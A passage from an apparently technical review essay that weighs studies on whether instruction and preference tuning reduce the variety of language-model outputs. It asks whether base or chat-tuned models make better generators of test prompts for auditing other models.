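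In a second task, people and models chose which of two animals, or of two US politicians, was more similar to a third. From the answers, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each item. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below the human level, although a few without preference tuning reached it. Preference tuning lowered the probability by 0.08 on average. The models' answers also lacked the extra disagreement about politicians found in people's answers. The Gemma models were a partial exception to the effect of preference tuning on both tasks.

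The study was designed to compare five pairs of models, but only one pair included a true base model, Llama 2 7B. At least 70% of that model's answers were invalid, so the team left it out of the results for both tasks. The remaining comparisons are between models with and without preference tuning, most of them already instruction-tuned. Like the summarisation study, they don't show how a base model would have done.

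Whether a base model can take part in a comparison may depend on how researchers prompt it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Base questions from the World Values Survey as text to complete, and 9,988 of its 10,000 answers were readable. This model is ten times the size of the one that failed the colour task, so its size may also have contributed to the result.

On that survey, the spread of the base model's answers was 1.22 times the human spread. Instruction tuning with the Tulu recipe cut the ratio by 0.63, to about 0.59, while accuracy at predicting individual answers rose by only 0.9 percentage points from 50.3%. Preference tuning then raised the ratio by 0.05, the opposite of what we would expect from Murthy and colleagues. Every post-trained model in the study had a ratio below 1.

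The base model also had the lowest Wasserstein distance from the human answers of any model tested, which suggests that its spread was not just noise. This distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The most accurate model, a Tulu 3 70B model further trained on the survey itself, predicted 57.9% of answers correctly, but its answers had only half the spread of the human answers.

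*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, adds that the base model's advantage depends on the question. It measures closeness by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. Base models generally came closer to the human distribution when people disagreed widely, while instruction-tuned models did better when people mostly agreed. A request for a new test scenario is probably more like the divided questions, because it has many good answers and no agreed best one. The benchmark contains no such requests, so this is an argument by analogy.

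A model may also be able to describe more options than it produces. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares matched base and post-trained models, distinguishes emulating a population (sampling answers as if from its members) from estimating how the population's answers are distributed. It cites earlier work in which models described the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it by sampling. If the same holds for test ideas, a chat-tuned model that keeps writing one kind of probe could still describe other kinds when asked. The paper also observes that the recent studies reporting similar answers across different simulated people tested mainly or only post-trained models. Those studies can show that the answers are too similar, but they can't show that post-training is the cause.

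### Stereotyped content

Low variety and stereotyping are different faults. Ten stories about nurses can have different plots and still make every nurse a woman. A generator could also produce the same story about a male nurse ten times, which would be repetitive but not stereotyped. Either fault could leave gaps in a test suite. If every prompt casts the expected person in a role, for example, the tests can't show how the target model treats someone unexpected.

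In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that post-training increases stereotyping. They gave 9,232 prompts to Llama 3 70B and its Instruct version. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with a statement, such as that "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Other words covered good and bad traits, and guilt and innocence.

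On the explicit prompts, the base model endorsed the association between black and something negative 49.6% of the time, and the Instruct model only 8.13%. On the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would score 50%, the base model paired black with something negative 64.1% of the time and the Instruct model 91.4%. So post-training removed most of the explicit stereotyping but greatly increased the implicit stereotyping.

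Sun and colleagues think the Instruct model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so whatever training discourages racial bias had no effect. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B models by copying the internal activations for the words into a second prompt, which asked whether the word meant a race or a colour. With the Instruct model's activations, the answer leaned towards colour as strongly as when the original prompt specified colour. With the base model's, it leaned very slightly towards race. Replacing the Instruct model's activations with ones from a prompt about race cut its rate of negative matches from 97.3% to 71.2%.

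This explanation also limits how far the result applies to a generator. A model that reads "black" as a colour and links it to bad things may partly be following ordinary English usage. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of the bare words, the 70B Instruct model made the stereotyped match 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased level. Test scenarios usually contain named people in recognisable situations, so they more closely resemble the prompts with names, where the bias disappeared.

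The percentages also don't show how strongly the model favored each answer, because Sun and colleagues always took the most probable one. A prompt where the probabilities are 55% and 45% counts the same as one where they are 95% and 5%, so the shift from 64.1% to 91.4% could come from small changes in probability on many prompts. The base model's 49.6% on explicit statements is about what random guessing would give, so it may reflect difficulty with rating scales more than partial agreement with the stereotypes.

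Alignment training does not always increase implicit bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, through alignment training. Explicit bias fell during training, almost to zero in the 3B model, while implicit bias stayed within a stable range. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in 2022. Their RLHF models expressed warmer sentiment towards all groups but had biases similar to those of the underlying models, at least at temperatures below 1. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) still calls the interaction between alignment and bias poorly characterised.

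These comparisons do not support a general claim that chat-tuned models are more stereotyped than their base models. Base models endorse stereotypes more when asked directly. In indirect tests the two are sometimes equal, and in one case the chat-tuned model is much more stereotyped. None of these studies had models invent characters or scenarios, as a test-prompt generator does. Google DeepMind's auditor found all-male heroes in Gemini 3 Flash, but that does not settle the question either, because the comparison was with another chat-tuned model.

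### What a difference between paired models can mean

A well-matched pair can show that post-training as a whole changed the output, but not always which part of it was responsible. Llama-Instruct went through instruction tuning, DPO and rejection sampling before Meta released it, and any of them could have caused its bias toward the number 7. Separating their effects requires checkpoints from each stage, such as those available for the Tulu models.

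The prompts usually differ too. West and Potts gave the chat-tuned models their usual chat formatting, and Llama-Instruct also got a system message calling it an expert at following instructions. The base model received plain text, sometimes with slightly different wording. The format may therefore account for some of the measured gap. This matters more to a researcher trying to explain the gap than to a tester choosing between two generators, who would use each in its own format anyway.

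Invalid answers also complicate these comparisons. West and Potts discarded them and kept sampling, which worked because only a small fraction of the integers were invalid. Their results show how varied the valid output is, but not how much sampling it took to get it. Murthy and colleagues got so many invalid answers from their base model that they gave up on it, so they could not measure its variety. A base model asked to write a long, coherent test scenario could well have the same problem.

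Even a real loss of variety may not make a generator less useful for testing. Random integers should all appear equally often, so a missing 4 is plainly a fault, and survey answers can be compared with human ones. Test prompts have no comparable standard. Human variety would be a poor one, because a tester may want a rare and dangerous situation to come up far more often than it does among real users. If post-training removes a hundred prompts from a generator's repertoire, they might all be muddled versions of a question it still produces, or they might include the only one that would have exposed a hidden behaviour. We cannot tell which by comparing the generators' text alone.

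## Experiments on which training stage narrows the output

Some developers publish checkpoints from between the base model and the finished assistant, so if one training stage caused most of the narrowing, a tester could generate prompts with the model from just before it. Researchers disagree about which stage that would be. Their experiments all measured the variety of a model's answers, and none used those answers as test prompts for a target model.

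### The random number 97

The argument started with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from Conjecture by a researcher who writes as janus. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. When janus repeatedly asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, it clearly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

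Janus thought this was more than a sharpened version of the base model. The two models' rankings of the numbers seemed unrelated. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answer about bugs, and raising it to 1.9 made the answer incoherent. Janus also rewrote part of the answer and let the model continue. It often returned to the same closing sentence, which left the question of bugs up to the individual, while davinci showed no such tendency.

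The narrowing also depended on the prompt's format. Questions and instructions were very likely to narrow the output, but when janus made the prompt look like a Python session, text-davinci-002's numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's.

Janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title, but later learned that OpenAI had not used it on text-davinci-002 and added a correction. OpenAI had instead used supervised training on highly rated samples, so the effect does not require reinforcement learning. Raters' preferences may still have contributed, because a model trained only on the answers that raters scored highest will also learn those preferences.

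A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and replaced davinci with code-davinci-002, the actual base model of the other two. The reply measured randomness as the entropy of the next token, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many numbers. The RLHF model did not share the preference for 97, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently more random than the others. On one further prompt the base model was the least random of the three, although text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number.

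This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Two of the four prompts imitated computer sessions, the format that *Mysteries of mode collapse* had already found to keep answers varied. Next-token entropy can also miss repetition in longer texts. Janus had passed on a story about an OpenAI model whose stories always ended at a wedding party after developers accidentally trained it too hard to write positive text. A commenter on the reply noted that each word in such stories could be hard to predict even though the ending never changed. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings, but the reply's author had already tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart.

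### Clusters of factual answers

Later researchers could use open models with published checkpoints from each training stage. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), Mingyi Liu, an independent researcher, attributes the narrowing to direct preference optimization (DPO). Liu wanted to know whether disagreement among a model's answers can reveal that the model is unsure, a method that works only if the answers vary. Liu took the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1, with a limit of 40 tokens in the main runs.

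To count distinct answers, Liu compared the sets of two-character sequences in each pair of answers. The overlap is the number of sequences in both sets divided by the number in either. Two answers go into the same cluster if their overlap is at least 0.4, or if a chain of answers that each meet this threshold connects them. This rule groups answers more by wording than by meaning. It would put "Yes, bugs are real" in a cluster with "No, bugs are not real" (an overlap of 0.62) but not with "Insects certainly exist" (0.03).

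The table gives the average number of clusters in ten answers. The number in brackets is how many of the 200 questions had all ten answers in a single cluster.

| Model family | Base | After instruction tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 9.26 (2) | not published | 3.58 (57) |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 9.28 (0) | 8.63 (3) | 8.01 (8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 | 9.46 (0) | 9.02 (0) | 9.31 (1) |

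Post-training as a whole had a large effect on Qwen3, but its developer has not published a checkpoint with instruction tuning alone. The evidence that DPO in particular narrows the output therefore comes mainly from Zephyr, which had instruction tuning followed by DPO. Liu emphasises that the share of single-cluster questions rose from 0.0% to 1.5% after instruction tuning and to 4.0% after DPO, but the second increase is a net change of only five questions. The average number of clusters fell by 0.65 after instruction tuning and by another 0.62 after DPO, so by that measure instruction tuning caused about half of the narrowing.

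Liu's better evidence against DPO is the average entropy per token in the Zephyr models' answers. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after instruction tuning and to 0.776 after DPO, so DPO lowered it more than twice as much. This result uses all 200 questions, but it has the weakness the commenter described. Token entropy measures how predictable the words are, and is only weak evidence of how many different things the model would say.

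Tulu 3 doesn't fit the explanation. Instruction tuning reduced the number of clusters, but the later stages, DPO and a round of reinforcement learning, reversed most of that reduction. The final model did not differ significantly from the base model. Liu concludes that how much the output narrows depends on the training recipe.

The size of the Qwen3 effect also depends on the length limit. On 50 questions, the chat-tuned model averaged 3.02 clusters with a limit of 40 tokens, 7.46 with 100 and 8.30 with 200. Answers that begin the same way can diverge later, and a 40-token limit cuts many of them off before they do. A test scenario may be several hundred tokens long, so the loss of variety by this measure could be much smaller than in the headline figures.

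The base models' counts may also be too high, because incoherent answers form new clusters. Liu inspected the Qwen3 base model's answers and found them factually meaningful, but did not score their coherence or remove incoherent ones. Some of the nine clusters found among ten answers could therefore be useless.

Liu's description of the clustering rule also conflicts with the reported results. If answers must reach a minimum overlap to share a cluster, raising that minimum can only split clusters. Yet Liu reports that the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 28% to 55% as the threshold went from 0.3 to 0.5. That would make sense if the threshold were a maximum distance between answers, in which case the real minimum overlap would be 0.6. The comparisons between models may still hold, but the absolute counts are hard to interpret until Liu clarifies the rule.

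### Similarity of open-ended answers

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowing originates in pretraining, when a model learns to favour certain answers, and that instruction tuning only brings this tendency out.

They used 100 open-ended requests, such as one for three instrumental songs to suit a rainy night, and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. They then measured the mean cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings (higher means less variety). The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check.

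| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and Fortier and colleagues call the later increases in similarity modest. That is fair for OLMo 3, but in the two Tulu models DPO closed about a third of the remaining gap between the similarity score and 1, which would mean identical answers.

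The table also has no column for base models. Fortier and colleagues left them out because getting coherent answers from a base model requires special prompts, which would have confounded the comparison. The high values after instruction tuning therefore don't show whether the base model was just as narrow or far more varied. Some similarity is unavoidable, because 50 good answers about music for a rainy night will all concern music and rain. The requests came from a set already known to produce similar answers, so ordinary requests may produce more varied ones.

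The same requests tended to produce the most similar answers at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994 between one stage and the next. If this also holds for requests to write probes, switching to an earlier checkpoint would make the answers to every request somewhat more varied, but the same requests would still produce the least varied answers.

### Planting metaphors in the training data

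To test whether instruction tuning can create a favourite answer, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves. They used 950 general pairs of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of these covered the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They also left out the comparisons they expected the model to favour, such as time with a river.

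After training, the model was asked for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. For most topics, one comparison was clearly more common than the rest, and the most common comparison appeared in 39% of answers on average. These comparisons can't have been copied from the new training examples, so they must have come from pretraining.

Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic to the training data. Adding the model's favourite comparison raised that comparison's average share from 39% to 69%. When they added its sixth favourite instead, that one still appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. They also tried food comparisons, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but the model used none of them and continued to call time a river.

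From this they conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one, but their next experiment shows that this is too strong. Repetition can also teach the model an unfamiliar idea, though less easily than a familiar one. The model learned the unfamiliar sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies in the training data, and the familiar river metaphor after only one.

The model saw even a single copy about fourteen times, because it went through the whole training set that often. But the set had fewer than a thousand examples, while commercial ones can have millions, and nobody has tested how many copies it would take at that scale. I expect commercial sets to contain many repeated patterns, especially where developers have used another model to write the answers. If hundreds of those answers suggest the same kind of test question, instruction tuning could well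 make a generator favour that kind of question even though its base model didn't.

### Making a base model converge

Testing the claim that narrowness comes from pretraining requires experiments on base models. Fortier and colleagues tried several ways of prompting three base models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a metaphor. The simplest prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions were varied, comparing time to a worm and a rubber band, among other things.

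They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text. With this addition, Llama 3.1 8B Base compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs, respectively. The assistant-like opening was enough to produce the kind of repetition that people usually attribute to chat tuning.

Time was an extreme case. For nostalgia, the most common comparison made up only 16% to 31% of answers, depending on the model, and for hope about a third. Some of the variety under the plain prompt may also be an artefact, because those answers often did not follow the "X is a Y" pattern and the program that extracted the comparisons sometimes failed to identify them correctly.

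Examples in the prompt had a similar effect, which depended heavily on the examples chosen. After three well-known metaphors, Llama 3.1 8B Base called time a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. After three less conventional ones, that fell to 29%, and the remaining answers used 26 different comparisons. A mixture with one well-known metaphor raised the figure to 79%. Examples about nature shifted the answers on other topics towards things like mist and seeds.

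The variety of a base model's output therefore depends on how it is prompted. If the example probes in the prompt are familiar tests, such as a user who wants praise for a poem, the model may well produce other familiar tests. Unusual examples that change from sample to sample would probably work better, though nobody in these studies tried this with test prompts.

Base models can also differ in their pretraining. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other two, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more text resembling instructions and answers. Recent web text also includes a lot of writing by chatbots. A base model trained on enough of it could reproduce a chatbot's narrow habits as soon as the prompt suggests that a chatbot is speaking. The model would then have learned the narrowness in pretraining, but the narrowness would have originated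 in the post-training of the chatbots that wrote the text. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining data, so their experiments can't rule this out.

They also found that the comparison produced most often sometimes differed between the base model, their own tuned version and Meta's Llama-Instruct. Instruction tuning therefore does more than expose one fixed set of preferences. A base model may have several comparisons that could become the most common, and the prompt or the training data may determine which one does.

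### The chat template

A chat-tuned model normally receives its input in a *chat template*, which uses special tokens and labels to mark what the user wrote and where the assistant should begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template by itself reduces variety. They gave five chat-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks including explaining things, continuing stories and recommending books.

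Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between continuations of the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. In one demonstration, Yun and colleagues asked a model 1,024 times for a random piece of news. Nearly all the headlines were about science when the template was used, but without it they also covered sport, health and politics.

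The special tokens were only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones made answers only a little more varied, and even plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" left answers less varied than a bare instruction did. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." has a similar effect on base models. In both cases, a cue that an assistant is about to speak narrows the output without changing the model's weights.

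When Yun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model themselves, the results were more mixed. Dropping the template made stories and explanations more varied but travel and book recommendations less varied. It also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 39% to 24%, and answers to general questions scored lower on a reward model. A version trained without any chat markers scored 44% on GSM8K, so the drop probably came from using a format the model had not been trained on.

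Yun and colleagues did not check how many of the more varied answers were usable, and they did not compare the models with their base versions. Their result still suggests a simple experiment for testers, which is to send a chat-tuned generator the bare instruction, without the chat template, and see whether the probes improve. This is only possible with open models, because a company's chat service normally adds the template automatically.

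### Measures, tasks and recipes

Liu and Fortier et al. both studied 8-billion-parameter Tulu models but got opposite results for the later training stages. Liu found slightly more clusters in the final model than after instruction tuning, while Fortier et al. found a clear rise in similarity. They used slightly different versions (Tulu 3 and Tulu 3.1), but these are similar enough that a difference in training recipe is unlikely to explain the opposite results.

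Comparing answers by embeddings instead of wording can change how narrow a model's output looks. By character pairs, Mistral 7B Instruct's answers formed a single cluster for 1% of Liu's 200 questions. By embeddings, they formed a single cluster for 78% or 92% of a set of 50 questions, depending on the embedding model. That gap is far larger than any between training stages in the first table. Liu used character pairs for all the comparisons between stages, so the preprint doesn't show how narrow the base models would look by embeddings.

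The embedding results also have problems. Ten answers to one question share a topic, which may be enough to put them in the same cluster. Liu checked some of the supposed single clusters with a model that tests whether one text implies another, and each answer implied the other in only 19% of pairs. The two embedding models also gave different results for which questions had the fewest clusters, with a correlation of just 0.033. Liu treats the high totals from both models as independent confirmation, but if both were measuring the same loss of meaning, I would expect their results to match more closely on which questions show it.

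The measure alone doesn't explain the Tulu results, however, because Fortier and colleagues also tried measures based on wording. The 8B model's answers became more alike in wording too, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.415 after instruction tuning to 0.484 after DPO and 0.506 after RLVR. In the OLMo 3 models, the later stage that appeared to narrow the output more depended on the measure, since DPO raised embedding similarity more and RLVR raised Self-BLEU more.

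The task is therefore the likelier reason for the conflicting results on Tulu. TruthfulQA questions usually have a correct answer. In Liu's example, all ten replies to a question about swallowing watermelon seeds said that the seeds pass through harmlessly. Repetition is appropriate for such questions, and a base model that gives varied answers may just be wrong more often. Fortier and colleagues chose requests with many good answers and allowed up to 2,048 tokens for each, which left much more room for shared phrases and formatting. Asking for a new test scenario is more like their task than Liu's.

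Training recipes do seem to explain the difference between Zephyr and Tulu 3 in Liu's own results, since the questions and the measure were the same. Both models used β = 0.1 for DPO, so the weight of the KL penalty can't be the reason. Their preference data differed, and Tulu 3 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The effect of a single recipe also depends on the task. Tulu's preference tuning slightly widened the spread of answers in the survey experiments described earlier, but made the models much more predictable in West and Potts's hide-and-seek game.

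The evidence doesn't point to a single stage. Instruction tuning narrowed the output in every family where Liu could measure it separately, and preference tuning can narrow it much further or hardly at all, depending on the recipe and the task. A checkpoint with only instruction tuning may therefore be a good compromise for writing probes, because it can follow a request but avoids any narrowing from preference tuning. Yun and colleagues tested one such checkpoint, Tulu 3 8B SFT. On a creative writing task, its output was more varied with its chat template (0.52) than the output of any of the other four models without theirs (0.42 to 0.48). The models came from different developers and differed in many other ways, so the lack of preference tuning may not be the reason.

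## Measurements that count only usable outputs

The most serious objection to writing probes with a base model is that its outputs may be varied but unusable. A generator that produces nonsense four times in five can look varied and still supply fewer usable tests than a repetitive one. Most of the comparisons so far either discarded invalid answers before measuring variety or counted them as variety. The studies below try to account for quality, but they measured the variety of programs, stories, answers and training data, and none ran the outputs as probes on a target model.

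### Counting distinct usable outputs

Shypula and colleagues call their measure *effective semantic diversity*. For K outputs sampled from the same prompt, it is

D = (number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / K

An invalid output adds nothing to the top of the fraction but still counts in K, so a model pays for every failure.

Suppose a base model and a chat-tuned model write ten probes each. Six of the base model's probes are unusable, and the other four test four different hypotheses, so D is 0.4. Nine of the chat-tuned model's probes are usable. Five of these test for flattery and the other four each test a different hypothesis, which makes five hypotheses and a D of 0.5. The chat-tuned model scores higher even though its usable probes are more repetitive.

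Shypula and colleagues compare the usable outputs alone by the share of pairs that differ in meaning, because D tends to fall as the sample grows. All six pairs of usable probes from the base model differ, compared with 26 of the 36 pairs (72%) from the chat-tuned model. So on the same twenty probes, the chat-tuned model scores higher per probe written, but the base model scores higher per pair of usable probes.

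### Programs and short stories

For the main experiment, Shypula and colleagues created 108 open-ended programming tasks by removing the goal from programming competition problems, leaving a description of the input, an example and the first line of a function. A prompt might specify only that the input is a list of tuples of four real numbers, and the model could then write any function that accepts it. The researchers sampled 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and counted two programs as having the same meaning if their outputs matched on every test input.

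This avoids using another language model as a judge, but it sets a low bar for novelty, since a program that adds 1 to another program's answer counts as having a new meaning.

The study compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, in two sizes each, with chat-tuned versions from Meta and the Tulu project. Every kind of post-training raised effective diversity over the base model. Instruction tuning raised it by 1.36 on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores (0.8 or more usually counts as large). Reinforcement learning added 2.49 over instruction tuning, though that comparison included only three Tulu models. DPO's gain over instruction tuning was 0.39, which was not statistically significant.

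The order reversed when only valid programs were compared, with preference-tuned models repeating themselves more than instruction-tuned ones (d = −1.31). Preference-tuned models were still more diverse per sample because they wrote many more working programs. This second comparison did not include base models.

It is unclear how the pairwise scores treat failures. A pair in which one program works and the other doesn't gets the maximum score in the main text but zero in the appendix. Under the main text's rule, broken programs would count as variety. According to the appendix, most of the experiments used D instead, which doesn't have this problem. The discrepancy also can't affect comparisons of valid programs alone.

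For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and one minus the similarity, so it is zero if the stories are identical or if either is worthless. The table shows the scores for the Llama 3.1 8B family, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three ways of writing the prompt.

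| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tulu 3, instruction tuning | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama-Instruct | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

Instruction tuning doubled the base model's score. Preference tuning then made the stories much better but also much more alike, so the score changed little. At 70 billion parameters, the base model was closer to the tuned models, scoring 15.3 compared with 19.4 after instruction tuning.

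These raw scores don't fit the paper's summary, which reports a large and statistically clear gain from preference tuning on stories. The average across all four Tulu families is 16.9 after instruction tuning and still 16.9 after DPO. A smaller test in the appendix, with ten other creative writing prompts, also found no significant difference between the two stages. All four of Meta's own chat models scored below their base models on stories, contrary to the claim that all post-training helps. The 8B Llama-Instruct also got lower quality ratings than its base model, which is odd for a model built to follow instructions and may be due to the prompt format.

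The advantage of instruction tuning over a base model is therefore better supported than any further advantage from preference tuning. But it applies to a budget of 32 samples, and Shypula and colleagues did not test whether the order changes with hundreds or thousands. In the earlier invented example, the chat-tuned generator led after five samples and the base generator led after fifty, because the common kinds of probe run out first.

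### Temperature and small models

Shypula and colleagues also ran three Llama 3.1 models on the programming tasks at a range of temperatures. The base model scored highest on a diversity measure based only on embeddings, although very few of its programs worked. A measure based on another language model's similarity judgements mostly rose with temperature and depended little on quality. Effective diversity was lower at both extremes, because a model repeats itself at very low temperatures and its programs stop working at very high ones.

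Shypula and colleagues then compared how many distinct programs models produce for their size. Larger models did better per sample, but small models had higher effective diversity per parameter, and those with around 500 million parameters were often the most efficient.

Dividing by parameter count heavily favours small models. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 times as many parameters as a 500-million-parameter model, so the small one comes out ahead even if it produces only a hundredth as many distinct programs per sample. This result is useful for someone who needs many drafts that take little compute. It matters less if each draft goes straight into a long audit, because the audit takes far more resources than generating the draft. Small models may also stop producing new programs sooner, a question Shypula and colleagues leave for further work.

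### One long answer or several short ones

A chat-tuned model's answers could also vary less because each one contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They used 434 questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information.

On the disputed questions, the chat model's answers averaged 412 words and the base model's averaged 37. For each question, Lake and colleagues took one answer from the chat model and five from the base model. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer covered, from 1 (the base answer is entirely new) to 5 (redundant), and separately rated how helpful the base answer was. If tuning had suppressed useful ideas, some base answers should have been both new and helpful.

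Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat answer already contained. On disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides and did so consistently. Lake and colleagues conclude that after tuning, answers vary less from one to the next but each covers more viewpoints, and little of value is lost.

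This convincingly explains much of the apparent narrowing in answers to questions, at least in a small model. It doesn't carry over easily to probes. A reader can take in five points of view from one answer, but a prompt that combines five tests is a different test from five separate prompts. If a user asks for praise, medical advice and help with a fraud in one message, the target may respond to the fraud and ignore the rest. The finding fits better where the generator lists test ideas for somebody else to develop, since one long answer could then contain as many ideas as several short ones.

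The method may also miss the outputs a tester wants most. GPT-4 rated how helpful each answer would be to someone asking a question, and a strange answer can score badly on that even if it contains a good idea for a test.

Lake and colleagues also gave the base model instructions and three example conversations. On the 50 open-ended requests, its helpfulness rose from 3.08 to 4.34 out of 5, close to the chat model's 4.94. Its answers became less varied, with the average overlap in wording between two answers rising from 0.11 to 0.24, but they remained more varied than the chat model's, which had an overlap of 0.34.

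### Drafting with a base model and refining with a tuned one

A tester could use both kinds of model. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that generates training data in two steps.

1. A base model reads three examples and writes a new one in the same format.
2. A chat-tuned model rewrites the draft, with instructions to correct errors and remove ambiguity but keep the theme.

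In one case, the base model wrote a problem about taking 45 pupils on a trip in buses that hold 23. Its solution was to rent one bus and put the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The second model added the condition that the school had no other vehicle and corrected the answer to two buses.

Zhu and colleagues tested the pipeline on problems like those in GSM8K. They generated 1,000 problems with each method, trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each set, and tested each copy on 500 real GSM8K problems. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity of the generated problems, and a lower value means the problems are more varied.

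| Source of the training problems | Similarity | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Base | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Base drafts refined by Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Base drafts refined by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

The paper's headline result is a 101% improvement in accuracy from its pipeline, from 17.8% to 35.8%. But that comparison adds two things at once, a base model to write the drafts and GPT-4o to refine them. Problems written by GPT-4o alone gave 22.4%, and 1,000 randomly selected real training problems gave 26.6%.

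A fairer test keeps the refining model fixed and changes only the model that writes the drafts. With GPT-4o as the refiner, switching from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct drafts to base-model drafts raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, from 30.8% to 35.8%. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the refiner, the same switch raised accuracy by 4.4 points, from 25.4% to 29.8%.

Even these gains are uncertain. With 500 test questions, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points if we treat the scores as independent. The paper also gives two accuracies for training on unrefined problems from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 17.8% in one table and 22.4% in another, a discrepancy as large as the benefit of using a base model.

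There is better evidence that refining preserves variety. The base model's problems had an average similarity of 0.313 before refinement and 0.305 or 0.302 afterwards. Refining the tuned model's drafts left their similarity at about 0.42, so it did not restore variety that the drafts lacked. However, embeddings mostly capture topic, and Zhu and colleagues told the refiner not to change the theme. The similarity scores also don't measure whether a refined probe would still test the same hypothesis.

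Results on other tasks were mixed. When the models wrote programming questions about predicting a function's output, the 70B base model copied phrases from the examples, and its output was less varied than the tuned model's. Training on base drafts refined by the 70B tuned model also gave lower accuracy than training on the tuned model's unrefined output, by 0.4 percentage points on that task and by one point on questions about Wikipedia articles.

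The advantage on maths problems also depended on having few examples. Zhu and colleagues increased the pool of examples from three to 3,000 and drew three at random for each new problem. Once the pool reached about 100, the tuned model alone did as well as the pipeline. Petri's library contains 181 seed instructions, so a tester who draws different seeds for each request may gain less from base drafts than one who starts with three. Zhu and colleagues did not test audit scenarios, which vary in more ways than school maths problems.

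### Switching models between words

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two models within a single answer. It first compares Llama 3 8B with its Instruct version on open-ended user requests. The base model gave 8.13 different answers in ten and the tuned model gave 2.58, so the base model was 3.15 times as diverse. A reward model gave the base model's answers an average quality score of 1.28 and the tuned model's 7.62, which is 5.95 times as high.

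The second ratio has no clear meaning. Reward models are usually trained on which of two answers people prefer, so only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to both scores would leave every preference unchanged but reduce the ratio to 1.56. The count of 8.13 includes answers of any quality, so it overstates the base model's useful variety by an unknown amount.

Their method chooses one of the two models at each step, switching only between words. The best of their rules works as follows.

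1. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, the program looks at the probability of the base model's most likely next token. If this is below a chosen threshold, the base model writes the next token.
3. If it is at or above the threshold, the tuned model writes it.

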